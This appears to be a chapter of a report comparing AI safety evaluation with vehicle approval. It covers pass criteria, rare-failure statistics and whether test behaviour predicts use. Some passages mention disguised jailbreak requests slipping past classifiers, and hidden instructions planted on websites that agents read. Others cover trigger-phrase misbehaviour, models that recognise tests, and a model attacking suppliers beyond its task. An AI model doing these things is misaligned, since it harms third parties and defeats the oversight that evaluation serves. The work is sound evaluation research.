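Under the August announcement, doubt about safety was a reason for stronger controls, as it is in vehicle approval. A manufacturer that cannot show its car is safe does not get approval, even if nobody has shown that the car is dangerous. A developer follows the opposite rule if it releases a model whenever tests fail to prove the model is dangerous.

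Once a model is too capable to pass by failing at dangerous tasks, the developer has to test its safeguards, which pass by performing well enough, as a car does. Human performance can serve as the yardstick. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the goal that the company's own testers become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) than all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

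Developers and regulators have four main options for the pass criterion. They can compare the model with a competent professional, the tools people already have, an earlier model, or a fixed level of ability.

### As good as a competent professional

The closest equivalent to the reference driver in AI testing is the human baseline, for which evaluators give the same task to people and to the model. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, proposed expressing a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a person needs for them.

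The people in METR's tests generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so three engineers who take 2, 4 and 8 hours give the task a length of 4 hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the next step, which is to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

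P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With β = 1 and a horizon of 5 hours, a model would complete 83 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of twenty-hour tasks.

There are few measured human times for the longest tasks, which matter most. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a version of the test with 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. To measure a 16-hour task properly, several engineers would each have to spend two working days on it, and some of them would fail. Having so few long tasks also makes the results imprecise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end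 of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimated time horizon.

The people METR tests also know less about each task than someone who does that work every day, so METR thinks they probably take longer. A reference driver who had never seen the road would be a flawed standard for the same reason.

Even a perfect time horizon would not show whether a model is as reliable as a person. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR has recorded how often people fail each task but usually reports horizons at a fixed success rate. It proposes comparing the model's success rates with people's instead. The horizon is then the task length at which the two success curves cross. This horizon is extremely unstable because nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere. A discussion on the forum LessWrong is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which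 is more than 800,000 years. One comment there notes that the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes if better-motivated engineers could do about twice as well on the longest tasks as the people METR tested.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) explains that METR's original tasks all came from software and research. A regulator that wanted a professional standard for legal advice or nursing would need to collect its own tasks and pay its own professionals.

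### Little help beyond existing tools

An uplift criterion is based on how much a model changes what people can do. This suits the evaluation of dangerous abilities, because a model that recites a textbook may score well on a biology exam without helping anyone who already owns the textbook. It also accounts for users who might misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to act on it.

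*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Neither group received a protocol, and both had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

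The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes in total, the trial is weak evidence for passing the models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, the trial would have needed roughly 250 people in each group.

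Other results favoured the AI group. Its members did better in four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. They also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times that of the others, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

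A regulator therefore could not use "no significant difference" as the criterion, because almost any model would pass a small trial. It would have to set a maximum acceptable uplift and require the whole plausible range of uplift to fall below it. By the pooled analysis, the models of mid-2025 would pass if the limit were a tripling of the success rate, but not if it were a doubling. The developers' own policies give no such number. Anthropic's threshold is whether a model "significantly" helps people with a basic technical background, and OpenAI's is whether it gives novices "meaningful" assistance.

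The comparison also depends on what counts as an existing tool. Hong's team blocked the control group from using AI models. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. But the older the date, the more artificial the control group becomes, because by 2026 it is hard to find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot.

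Results also go out of date as models and users change. Hong's paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session, and by then developers had released newer models. The volunteers struggled to get correct genetic sequences out of the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. More experienced users might have got more out of the same models.

### No worse than an earlier model

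A developer can compare a new model with one already on the market instead of with people or an absolute limit. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes some use of this idea. The Code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. Companies that sign it must have independent outsiders evaluate their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a wiki article on the Code, a company can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark results. Companies also don't have to publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

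Evaluators can compare a model with an earlier one without defining a reference human, as the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain test shows. GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would fail a "no worse than before" criterion however realistic the scenario was.

A regulator learns little from the comparison if the earlier model was never shown to be safe. Also, if "comparable" allows each release to cause 10 per cent more harm than the last, the tenth release after the original could cause 2.6 times as much harm as the original. American regulators face the same difficulty with medical devices, most of which reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may have entered the market the same way. Regulators could limit this drift by always comparing with the original, but a model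 from several years ago is a poor comparison for one that can operate a computer.

Benchmarks also saturate. Two models that both answer 98 per cent of the questions correctly are equal on the benchmark, although one may be far better at tasks it leaves out. Companies usually release a frontier model because it can do more than the last one. The criterion therefore suits small updates and cheaper versions of existing models better than new frontier models. It also suits safeguards, which do the same job in each release. Anthropic, for example, promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it introduced against chemical and biological misuse.

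### Fixed capability thresholds

Capability thresholds, the criterion developers now use most, set a level of ability in advance. Many of them still include a comparison with people, tools or a past rate of progress. The table gives examples from the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 and from OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at its High level, and during development as well for models at its Critical level.

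| Developer and area | Ability that crosses the threshold | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | Lets a well-funded team do without one of the world's leading specialists | The few hundred people with that expertise |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Its own staff, and the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI |
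| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving each researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Its researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time, for several months | Pace of progress in 2024 |
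| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | None |

Thresholds let a developer prepare before a model reaches them, and they apply regardless of what competitors sell. Some are also fairly exact. Anthropic defines a doubling of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate is therefore 81-fold, not 18-fold.

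Most AI developers' thresholds, however, lack an agreed test. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet describe in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. Its original policy paired levels of ability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Vehicle regulators also moved towards safety cases with Regulation No. 185, but manufacturers submit theirs to an authority, while AI developers apply their thresholds themselves.

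OpenAI is looking for something easier to count. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that the industry should agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester splits a text into N pieces (words or parts of words), records the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, and calculates

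perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Suppose one company's model treats "lighthouse" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another's splits it into "light" and "house" and gives each 1/2. Both models give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare across laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its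 internal code.

A model could become much better at planning an attack while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity might still work as a trigger for closer testing, which is how the EU uses training compute. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first threshold, but it wants developers to cross it only if they can monitor their models reliably. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces this condition to an essay of 22 November, in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed before each threshold.

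### When the model is better than the experts

A limit on how far AI may surpass people only works if there is a measure of how good people are. Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have compared models with the best people they could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders who included laypeople, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

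The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The sessions narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

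If a model had to be no more persuasive than an expert, the models in the study, which were already on sale, would have failed when taken together. But the result depends on how the reference human and the model are allowed to work. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Nobody would slow down an automated car's reactions to make the comparison with a human driver fair, because fast reactions prevent crashes. In persuasion, speed is part of what worries people, so a developer could bring a model back to roughly expert level by making it slower and briefer.

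A persuasiveness score also does not distinguish good uses of persuasion from bad ones. Raising more money for a children's charity, for example, should not count as a failure. A better test would compare how the model persuades with how a careful professional would, for instance by requiring that it state only facts it can support. Testers can check this claim by claim, whereas the study's participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and were persuaded about equally by both.

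A model can also outperform experts and still fall far short of the abilities that developers set as thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion strong enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests, as the blogger thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which criticises the level's removal. In the study, 48 per cent of the people who opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI did better than every human group but remained far below the old threshold. Since 2025 OpenAI has dealt with persuasion outside the framework, through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them, so a result like this one does not trigger any action under the framework.

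When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

### When one model does the work of thousands

The canvassers in the study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so AI models together reach that many people in less than a minute. A model can therefore meet a professional standard in each conversation and still do more harm in total than any one professional could.

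Suppose a pharmacist gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, and a model does so at the same rate. A thousand pharmacists who each answer 10,000 questions a year will make about 1,000 dangerous mistakes. If the model answers the same ten million questions, the expected number is also 1,000. But the pharmacists' mistakes are mostly unrelated, so their total will be close to 1,000 every year. The model's mistakes may come from a single fault, such as an error about how two drugs interact. The model might then make no dangerous mistakes in nine years out of ten and 10,000 in the tenth, which gives the same average.

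Vehicle fleets have this problem too, as in Cummings's example of the blocked street. A model's developer can also add users much faster than a car manufacturer can build cars. If free advice leads people to ask ten times as many questions, the expected number of mistakes rises to 10,000, although many of those people would otherwise have had no advice. A pass criterion based on a professional's error rate would therefore need a second limit, on the total harm from a single fault. A developer could stay within that limit by releasing the model to a few users first or by sending the most dangerous questions to a different system.

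Some thresholds already compare a model with an organisation instead of a person. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, refers to its entire research staff. Such a comparison is closer to how companies use AI, but no one can recruit competing AI laboratories as a control group. The company would therefore have to judge from its own records.

### Where a careful professional is the right standard

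A professional standard works when professionals already do the same task with the same information, someone can establish the right answer afterwards, and doing the task better does not make the system more dangerous. The mole checker sold only to clinics meets all three conditions. Suppose testers show a panel of dermatologists photographs of 200 laboratory-confirmed melanomas and a larger number of harmless moles. The typical panel member recognises 170 of the melanomas and wrongly suspects one harmless mole in five. To pass, the app must find at least 170 melanomas with no more false alarms. Testers would check this separately for each skin type, because a good average could hide a poor result on dark skin.

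As with the rule about preventable collisions, the app is not penalised for missing a melanoma that no dermatologist on the panel recognises from the photograph. To count as careful, it would have to refer doubtful cases to the doctor instead of guessing, as a careful dermatologist who is unsure takes a tissue sample.

Fixing small software bugs is another suitable task, because engineers can do it in an hour or two and automated tests can check the result. Transcribing a doctor's dictation and matching invoices to orders are suitable too. The standard also suits a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, even though the main model is too capable to pass a test of its own. Trained reviewers can judge the same messages, and the classifier has to catch at least as many forbidden ones as the reviewers do without blocking more innocent ones.

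Evaluators can use professional conduct as a standard even when they cannot use professional ability. A contractor hired to work on one company's software does not attack that company's suppliers on their own initiative. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in more than a quarter of the institute's runs, so evaluators can conclude that it fell short without measuring how often contractors do this. Testers can also build scenarios to check whether a model stays within the access it was given, reports its mistakes and says when it does not know something, as careful professionals do.

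The standard works only if the product keeps to a narrow task. If the maker of the mole checker added a text box, patients might ask whether to stop taking a medicine that makes their skin sensitive to sunlight. The panel of dermatologists would have tested the app only on photographs, so nobody would have compared its answer with a pharmacist's.

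## How much a finite number of tests can show

The panel of dermatologists missed 30 of the 200 melanomas, so testers can compare an app with the panel using a few hundred photographs. Fatal crashes and dangerous answers are much rarer. Testers may run thousands of tests without seeing one, and then have to work out what they can conclude from those results.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and each test is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet in use. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, the tester looks for the p at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

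(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 per cent. After 3,000, it could be one in a thousand.

This bound has 95 per cent confidence, meaning that if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, more than 95 per cent of such test runs would have contained a failure. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

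The 3 depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. With no failures, it becomes 4.6 for 99 per cent confidence and 0.7 for 50 per cent. At 95 per cent, one failure raises it to 4.7 and two raise it to 6.3.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. An automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, over 200 times the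 human rate.

A test with no fatal crashes is the easiest case, but even a very good car will eventually be involved in a fatal crash. The table shows the miles needed to answer three questions at 95 per cent confidence. The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
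| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car were only 5 per cent safer than people, the last figure for deaths would be 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like these, including others from Mobileye and Volvo, use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution, and it matters little for the 11 billion, over which the cars would have about 99 deaths. But it matters a great deal for a much safer car. If a car were 90 per cent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula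 would require about 70 million miles, a quarter of the distance needed even with no deaths.

The benchmark also has to match the operational design domain (ODD). Kalra and Paddock used the human death rate for all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads. A system designed for motorways should be compared with human driving on motorways, and the lower the death rate there, the more miles the comparison needs.

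### The European figure

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. Showing that vehicles meet this figure would take 30 million hours of operation without a death, or 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night.

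There have mostly been too few driverless vehicles to collect those hours quickly. Since 2022 the EU has allowed at most 1,500 registrations a year of each driverless type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting that limit with automated valet parking, but did not change the footnote. If a manufacturer sold 1,500 vehicles and each ran ten hours a day, collecting the hours would take about five and a half years.

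A rate per hour also allows slow vehicles more deaths per kilometre. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, a shuttle that averages 20 km/h would have one death every 200 million km, while a car that averages 100 km/h would have one every billion km. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, stress that the figure is only an example. Manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries, collisions or the energy of impacts. They need not use accident data if none exists for a truly comparable service. The guidance also notes that the figure does not reflect competent and careful driving. It comes from overall accident data, so it is probably easier to meet than the reference-driver standard.

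### Testing rare situations and weighting them

Most hours on the road contain nothing difficult, so a clean hour proves little. Scenario-based testing skips the easy hours. Engineers test the dangerous situations directly, estimate how often the system fails in each, and multiply by exposure, the frequency of that situation in real use:

overall failure rate = Σ (exposure to situation i × failure rate in situation i)

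The table applies this to an imaginary motorway driving system that has passed every simulated test, under the cautious assumption that every collision causes a death.

| Situation | Exposure | Clean tests | Failure rate could still be | Deaths per hour could still be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | Once in 100 hours | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10⁻⁸ |
| Cut-out that reveals a stationary car | Once in 1,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
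| Pedestrian on the carriageway | Once in 100,000 hours | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |

After 3.3 million simulated tests, the three risks add up to 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, less than a third of the European figure. On real motorways, the cars would have to drive 300 million hours to meet 3,000 pedestrians.

The saving depends on accurate exposure figures and a complete list of situations. If pedestrians appear once in 10,000 hours, encounters with them alone could account for the whole target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If an unlisted situation occurs once in a million hours and always kills someone, it adds 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the target.

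The same problem arises within each row, because engineers who choose the closest cut-ins will see more failures than they would with typical ones. They have to weight those tests by how often such close cut-ins occur on the road. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method if the weights reflect real frequencies, but warn that accident data is hard to break down to match a particular ODD. Data on the most severe crashes is also scarce. The method also requires the simulator's results to match what happens in real driving.

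Manufacturers can also divide a target between parts of the system. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss the person. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both fail once in 100 million encounters. The manufacturer can then test each sensor on about 30,000 pedestrians instead of testing the whole car on 300 million. But suppose all the misses happen in fog, which affects 1 per cent of encounters and makes each sensor miss one pedestrian in 100. Each sensor still misses one in 10,000 overall, but they now fail together once in a million encounters, 100 times as often.

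### When to stop

Engineers who weight by exposure can calculate how many tests they need. They choose an acceptable overall rate, divide it among the situations and run enough tests for each. They can't calculate this from coverage alone, because even 100 per cent coverage shows only which situations they have tried, not the remaining risk of a crash. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that current practice has no sound rule for when to stop testing. They would base the rule on how much remaining risk assessors will accept.

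They also dispute the assumption that scenario tests always improve safety more than ordinary driving does. In a study of large IBM software systems, more than 60 per cent of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing many of these faults would hardly make the software safer.

Their model compares the two methods when a fault lies within one type of scenario. Suppose the fault affects 1 per cent of cases in one of 100 types, and the team can run 10,000 tests. If it runs 100 tests of each type, it has a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault. If it draws all 10,000 situations at random from real driving, its chance is only about 10 per cent when that type makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, but it would almost certainly find the fault when the type makes up 20 per cent.

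Testers also have to decide in advance when to stop testing. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases still has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If the manufacturer makes a small change after each failed run and tries again, it has a better than even chance of a run without failures within 14 attempts, even if none of the changes helped. An authority therefore needs to know about the failed runs too. The same applies when an AI developer tests dozens of versions of a model before release.

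Manufacturers have design reviews and component tests to draw on before the first test, which the discussion so far has ignored. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, describes work that revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem by asking how much driving adds to the claims an engineer could already make. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a vehicle meets the European figure exactly, and believe that otherwise it is ten times worse. After 3 million clean hours, a tenth of what the rule of three requires, they can be 99 per cent sure. If the alternative is that the vehicle is only twice as bad, the same 3 million hours raise their confidence only to 92 per cent. The result depends heavily on what the engineers believed beforehand, so an authority has to examine the evidence for those beliefs.

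### Ten thousand clean prompts

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test prompts and gets no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, as many as 3 answers in 10,000 could still be dangerous, which is 300,000 in a billion uses. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use it, so it reached a billion uses in about ten hours. To show that at most 1,000 answers in a billion would be dangerous, the developer would need 3 million test prompts with no dangerous answers.

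Running three million prompts costs far less than driving 275 million miles, but the answers have to be graded. Developers usually use another model for this, and graders make mistakes. If the grader notices only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n, and the 10,000 prompts are compatible with as many as 600,000 dangerous answers in a billion. Vehicle testers hardly need this correction, because fatal crashes rarely go unnoticed.

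### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A record of passes and failures leaves out useful information. Two prompts may both get a safe answer even though one had a one in a million chance of a dangerous answer and the other had practically none. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic used such differences in probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

They first estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is producing a specific text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of that text, so they can measure chances far too small to observe. For broader behaviours, they collect many answers to the same query and count. They then convert each probability into a score,

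ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look only at the queries with the highest scores. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly along a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-riskiest has a 10⁻¹² probability of producing the behaviour and the riskiest has a 10⁻⁸ probability. Going from the riskiest one in 100 queries to the riskiest one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 12 to 8. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 200,000 attempts, the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 3,600, and the riskiest of a million about once in 235. A tester who only read the answers to the original 1,000 queries would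 almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

The researchers checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries, up to about a thousand times as many as they had used to make the forecasts. They reported that 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding where a model needs more work, but a pass mark would need a margin of at least a factor of ten. A thousandfold extrapolation from 10,000 test prompts reaches 10 million uses, and a billion uses is 100 times more than that.

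The forecast also assumes that the riskiest queries in the test are evidence of worse ones to come. This assumption fails if a model misbehaves only when a query contains one particular phrase, since every query without the phrase may have a near-zero probability of triggering the misbehavior. The forecast further requires that the model behave in the test as it would in use.

### Usage studies as exposure data

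Vehicle engineers estimate exposure from recordings of traffic. AI developers hold records of what their users ask, and several have published summaries that protect users' privacy. Exposure differs between products even when their models have similar abilities. In OpenAI's study, about 4 per cent of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. In Anthropic's Economic Index of the same year, 37 per cent of conversations with Claude involved computing and mathematical work. The companies sorted conversations differently, but a failure rate weighted for one product would still not fit the other.

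Exposure data is most useful for rare and sensitive subjects. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intentions, or 500,000 in a billion. It also reported that an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Applying the remaining 9 per cent to those 500,000 messages gives 45,000 unsatisfactory replies in a billion messages. That is probably too high, because OpenAI chose hard conversations for the test, just as an engineer might choose only the closest cut-ins. A fair estimate would need the share of real conversations that are as hard as those in the test.

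Developers can avoid the weighting by testing a new model on a random sample of real conversations, which already contains each subject in the right proportion. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a similar method for cars, in which engineers run new software against complete recordings of earlier test drives. Both methods have trouble as soon as the new system acts differently from the old one, because the user's second message in a recorded conversation answers the old model's reply, and the other cars in a recorded drive react to the old software's driving.

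Published usage studies are too coarse for a safety case. A category such as "health" includes both a question about vitamins and a question about an overdose. An outside assessor would need much finer categories, and only the developer can count how much usage falls into each. The figures also go out of date when a product gets a new feature or attracts a new kind of customer.

### Where the assumptions fail

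Exposure figures become unreliable when attackers search for the prompts that testers missed. Suppose one prompt in a billion in ordinary traffic makes a model explain how to produce a poison. A test of ten million prompts drawn from that traffic would almost certainly miss it. If an attacker finds it and thousands of people copy it, its exposure may rise to one in 100,000, even though the model has not changed. To assess the risk from attackers, developers do better to measure how long skilled testers take to get past the safeguards. That time indicates how much effort an attack takes, but not how many people will try.

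The rule of three also requires independent tests. Developers often produce 10,000 prompts by writing 100 templates and filling in each one 100 ways. If the model handles one version of a template well, it will probably handle the others too, so testing the others adds little evidence. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 10,000 prompts count as only about 200, and the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. In a billion uses, that would mean up to 15 million failures instead of 300,000.

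Failures in use are not independent either, as with the model that gave pharmacy advice. If thousands of copies of an agent rely on the same website and someone plants hidden instructions there, the copies may all fail on the same morning. Tests from the month before could not have included the altered page. Testing one agent at a time also misses the mistakes that agents pass to each other when they work together.

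Layers of protection can share a weakness, as the camera and the radar do in fog. A forbidden request disguised as a scene from a novel, for example, may get past both a model and a classifier. So if the model wrongly answers one forbidden request in 1,000 and the classifier misses one in 1,000, the combined failure rate may be higher than one in a million. The developer can check by testing the classifier on the requests that got past the model, instead of on a fresh sample.

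Some harms are too rare to measure with any of these methods. Vehicle engineers can partly avoid the problem by counting less serious, more common events. Kalra and Paddock's figures show about 174 reported crashes for every death, so a car that crashes far less often will probably kill fewer people too. No comparable record shows how many partly useful answers about a pathogen lead to one attack, so an AI developer cannot use the number of such answers to estimate the risk of an attack.

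For the most severe harms, even one event may be too many. If the public would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of one catastrophe across a billion uses, the developer would need to test 300 billion prompts without a catastrophe. Zhao and colleagues note that testing alone cannot demonstrate reliability at such levels for cars either. Testers may also be unable to recognise a failure, because the harm happens weeks later, outside the conversation. The developer then has to show that the model lacks the ability or the permissions to cause the harm.

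## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

All the bounds on failure rates assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the tests. With a car, the main reason to doubt this is the testing equipment, because a simulator may get the physics wrong. AI evaluators have the same doubt about their simulated offices and networks. They must also ask whether the model performed as well as it could and whether it recognised that it was being tested.

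### How a manufacturer shows that its simulator is credible

Manufacturers run most scenarios in simulation, so one error in the simulator can distort thousands of results. The European Commission's 2022 regulation therefore makes them assess the simulator before they use its results for approval. It calls the linked programs that imitate the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle a toolchain. In a "simulation handbook", the manufacturer shows that it has taken these steps:

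1. State what the toolchain is for, what it simplifies and how closely it has to match reality.
2. Check the code for errors, and try a wide range of inputs to find combinations that produce unrealistic behaviour.
3. Change the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most.
4. Compare simulated runs with real ones, for example by the vehicle's position over time or the moment it starts to brake.
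5. Estimate how far errors in the data and the assumptions could shift the result, and add a safety margin where necessary.

Suppose a simulator assumes that a car brakes at 7 m/s², but on a damp track the car manages only 6.5. From 60 km/h, it stops in 19.8 m in the simulator and 21.4 m on the track. If the simulated car stops 1 m short of a pedestrian, the real one would hit the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. Comparing the simulator with real runs would reveal the error of about 1.5 m, and the manufacturer could correct the simulator or accept only simulated stops that leave a margin larger than the error. At 130 km/h the same error grows to about 7 m, so a margin checked only at 60 km/h would be far too small.

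For this reason, the assessment also sets the uses for which the toolchain counts as credible. In June 2026, UN drafters added a similar duty to the new global rules, requiring manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations, according to the amendment listed on GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission's regulation also requires manufacturers to keep every version of the toolchain whose results they submit, and to be able to repeat exactly any run that involved chance.

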